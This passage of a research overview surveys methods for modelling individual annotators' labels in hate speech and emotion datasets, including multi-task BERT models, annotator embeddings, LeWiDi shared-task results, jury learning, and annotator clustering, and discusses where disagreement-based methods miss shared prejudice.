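Annotators are hard to compare in most datasets because they label different posts. The Gab dataset, for example, has 18 annotators but only about three labels per post. A model can fill in the missing labels by predicting how each annotator would label every post.

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) compares three ways to use BERT to predict each annotator's labels. An ensemble trains a separate model for each annotator, which is slow when there are many. A multi-label model processes a post once and outputs a probability for every annotator. A multi-task model also processes the post with layers shared by all annotators, but has a separate output layer for each one, like the basic model that Orlikowski and colleagues used. For the Gab data, the output is 18 predicted labels per post. A majority vote can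 combine these into one answer, and their spread shows how uncertain that answer is.

Training on individual labels also avoids contradictions that majority labels can create. Two posts may contain the same insult but go to different annotators. Three lenient annotators label one post harmless, and three strict annotators label the other hateful. A classifier trained on the majority labels then gets conflicting labels for the same insult, even though every annotator was consistent.

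The multi-task model performed as well as or better than a classifier trained on majority labels on all seven tasks (hate speech on Gab and six emotions in Reddit comments). Its uncertainty also matched annotators' disagreement better than the usual estimates did, so a platform could use it to decide which posts to send to human moderators. However, *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* (2023) describes a multi-task model that failed to beat an ordinary BERT classifier in a competition with four datasets. Its developers attribute this to scoring rules that measured the overall level of disagreement rather than individual annotators' views.

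Another approach represents each annotator as a learned list of numbers, called an embedding, and combines it with the text. Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, using a task where crowd workers decided how two neighbouring passages relate, for example whether one gives the reason for the other. With 5 possible labels, the embedding model predicted 84% of individual workers' labels, compared with 44% for a classifier trained on majority labels. With 17 labels, the figures fell to 44% and 28%. The multi-task design scored 34% with 5 labels and 10% with 17. A method that works when annotators choose between "toxic" and "not toxic" may therefore fail when they choose from a detailed list of types of hate speech.

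Researchers could use predictions for all 18 Gab annotators to repeat the comparison of groups A and B without collecting new labels. But when an annotator has labelled few posts, a shared model relies heavily on what it learned from the others, so it may make her look more typical than she is. Researchers should therefore check any suspicious pattern against the annotators' actual labels.

### Results from the shared task

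Learning With Disagreements is a series of competitions for systems that predict annotators' differing labels. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) describes the second edition, which covered misogyny, hate speech and offensive language. The third had no dataset of toxic language, but it directly tested predictions for individual annotators. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) report the results in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*. The table compares the best system on each dataset with a baseline that always gives the most common label.

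| Dataset | Annotators | Error of the baseline | Error of the best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony in online replies | 506 | 31.6% | 28.9% |
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | 872 | 23.9% | 15.6% |
| Similarity of questions, rated −5 to 5 | 4 | 36.2% | 8.0% |
| Inference between sentences | 4 | 34.5% | 12.4% |

For the irony and inference tasks, the error is the share of wrong predictions, with each possible inference label counted separately. For the two rating tasks, it is the average distance between the predicted rating and the annotator's rating, as a share of the scale.

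The large gains came on datasets where the same four people labelled every item and wrote explanations, which the best systems used. The irony dataset is more like a typical toxicity dataset, with hundreds of crowd workers and about five labels per item. The winning system, Opt-ICL, improved on the baseline there by less than three percentage points, and no other system was significantly better than the baseline.

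Opt-ICL gives a large language model as many of an annotator's earlier labels as fit in the prompt, followed by the new text. The runner-up, which Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, worked similarly but used ten examples per annotator. The earlier labels helped Opt-ICL a great deal, while adding demographic information made almost no difference. Knowing annotators' nationality and ethnicity did help a team that used a smaller model. On the whole, these results support Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that a person's own labels are a better guide than the groups they belong to.

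Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well these systems would predict the labels of someone new, such as the first Roma annotator to join a project.

### Training on the spread of labels

A simpler option is to train a model on the share of annotators who chose each label. If two out of five call a post toxic, its target is 0.4 instead of "not toxic". Training usually minimises the cross-entropy, which for this post is:

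−[0.4 × log q + 0.6 × log(1 − q)]

Here q is the model's predicted probability of "toxic". The expression is smallest when q is 0.4, so the model learns to reproduce the split.

Training on the full spread of labels can also improve predictions of the majority label. In the experiments by Yung and colleagues with 17 labels, a model trained on the full spread chose the majority label 47% of the time, compared with 44% for one trained only on majority labels. It also predicted the spread better than the embedding model did, although the embedding model was better with five labels. In the 2025 shared task, the best system predicted the share of annotators who would find a reply ironic and was off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline.

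The spread of labels leaves out the most useful information for detecting bias, which is who chose each label. Two posts may each get 40% "toxic" labels, one because its wording is vague and everyone hesitates, the other because nearly all annotators with low racist-beliefs scores flag it and nearly all the others don't. Both have a target of 0.4, so a model trained on these targets can't learn the difference.

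### Choosing whose labels count

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that lets a classifier's operator decide whose views it should follow. The training data contain each annotator's labels and characteristics, such as gender, race and politics. The operator describes a jury, for example six women and six men, split evenly between four racial groups. For each new comment, the system repeatedly draws annotators who fit the description, predicts how each would rate the comment and averages their ratings. The final rating is the median of these averages. The operator can also see how each juror would probably vote and how often a different jury of the same composition would decide otherwise.

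The predictions for individual jurors were off by an average of 0.62 rating points, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier. Some of that improvement is unavoidable, since a classifier that gives one answer for everybody must be wrong about some people when they disagree. But the system also predicted the combined ratings better, with an average error of 0.27 compared with 0.41. Juries designed by 18 moderators of online communities included 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as the dataset's implicit jury. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifier's decisions, which shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new decisions were better.

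The system can also find the smallest change in a jury that would reverse a decision. For example, if 90% of Roma users and 38% of other users would flag the post about number 12, an average of 47% of a 12-person jury with two Roma members would flag it. With three Roma members, the average would be 51%. If the forum removes posts that more than half of a jury would flag, it would keep the post in the first case and remove it in the second.

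An operator can also select jurors by their measured attitudes if the project recorded them. The forum could leave annotators with high racist-beliefs scores off juries for posts about ethnic groups while keeping their labels in the dataset. But an operator could just as easily fill a jury with prejudiced annotators, and Gordon and colleagues present the method as a tool for well-intentioned people.

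### Grouping annotators by agreement

Many datasets identify annotators only by anonymous numbers. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, sort such annotators into clusters by how they label. They measure each pair's agreement on the items both have labelled, usually with Cohen's kappa, and use 1 minus the agreement as the distance between the two. A standard algorithm then groups annotators who are close together. For Nigerian Pidgin tweets, for example, it divided 11 annotators into clusters of three, three and five. The labels each cluster gives a text are combined into one, and a model learns to predict one label per cluster.

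The researchers used 40 datasets on hate speech, sentiment and emotion in 18 languages, but could cluster annotators in only 15 of them. In the others, the same annotators had labelled every item, so each person became a cluster. The table shows results for the six hate speech datasets with clustering. The scores are macro-F1, which gives rare and common labels equal weight. The last two columns show results from the multi-task design.

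| Language | Trained on majority labels | One output per annotator | One output per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 71.6 | 71.5 | 72.5 |
| English | 47.4 | 71.9 | 73.6 |
| Igbo | 83.7 | 88.2 | 84.0 |
| Oromo | 64.6 | 61.9 | 71.9 |
| Somali | 50.4 | 61.9 | 59.4 |
| Tigrinya | 67.8 | 73.3 | 71.1 |

Clusters beat majority labels on all six datasets but beat individual annotators on only three. With the ensemble and multi-label designs, clusters beat individual annotators on five. The 26-point gain over majority labels in English is misleading because the majority-label baseline had apparently learned almost nothing. It scored 47.4, about what a program would score by calling every post harmless.

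The clearer benefit of pooling similar annotators is practical, because each model gets more examples and fewer models are needed. For the Nigerian Pidgin tweets, one annotator had supplied 46% of the labels and another only 4%, too few to train a good model of the second annotator.

Clusters could also help find a prejudice that nobody thought to ask about. If one cluster flags far more AAE posts than another but the same share of matched posts, researchers have reason to investigate. However, the algorithm always returns the number of clusters it was set to find, even if annotators differ only by chance, so researchers should check that the clusters still differ on posts that were not used to form them.

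Overall agreement may also miss a prejudice that affects few posts. Suppose two annotators label 100 posts, of which 30 are toxic, and disagree only on two hostile posts about Roma families, which one of them labels non-toxic. Their kappa would be 0.95, so the algorithm would probably put them in the same cluster. Measuring agreement only on posts about Roma families would separate them more reliably, but someone would have to suspect the prejudice in advance.

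### What disagreement can miss

A model that accurately predicts annotators' labels will also reproduce the prejudiced ones. If most annotators in a pool see nothing wrong with hostile posts about Roma families, a majority vote over the predictions will label those posts harmless, just as the original vote did. The measured gains are not evidence against this, because Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues and Belay and colleagues both scored their models on how well they predicted majority labels. A model that agreed with an unprejudiced minority would have scored lower.

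Disagreement is hard to interpret when groups are small. Prabhakaran and colleagues left out groups with fewer than 50 annotators. Given the variation they found between people, the average kappa of a group of four would have a standard error of about 0.13, more than twice the gap between Black and white annotators. Reliably detecting a gap that small would take roughly 440 annotators per group.

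Having few labels per post causes similar trouble. If 38% of a forum's users find a post offensive, three randomly chosen users will give it a unanimous label 29% of the time. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) used a dataset with about 3.4 labels per comment to estimate how much of a classifier's error came from human disagreement that no model could predict. The estimates ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%, depending on the statistical method. The only conclusion that held in every check was that the share was at least about 33%.

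Disagreement between people is also an imperfect guide to where a language model's labels need checking. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) tested four small models from 2024 on four content moderation datasets. The models were less certain about posts that divided human annotators. But when a model chose a label that no annotator had chosen, the larger of the four were more confident than the smaller ones.

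A prejudice is hardest to detect when nearly everyone in the annotator pool shares it. If 95% of annotators see nothing wrong with a post, five annotators chosen at random will all label it harmless 77% of the time. None of the methods above would then flag the post, because they all rely on disagreement between annotators.

A project can look for such posts by having people from outside the pool review a random sample of the posts labeled unanimously. For posts about Roma families, the reviewers could be Roma users who know the forum's rule. If 5% of the posts that everyone called harmless break the rule, a random sample of 60 of those posts has about a 95% chance of including at least one violation.
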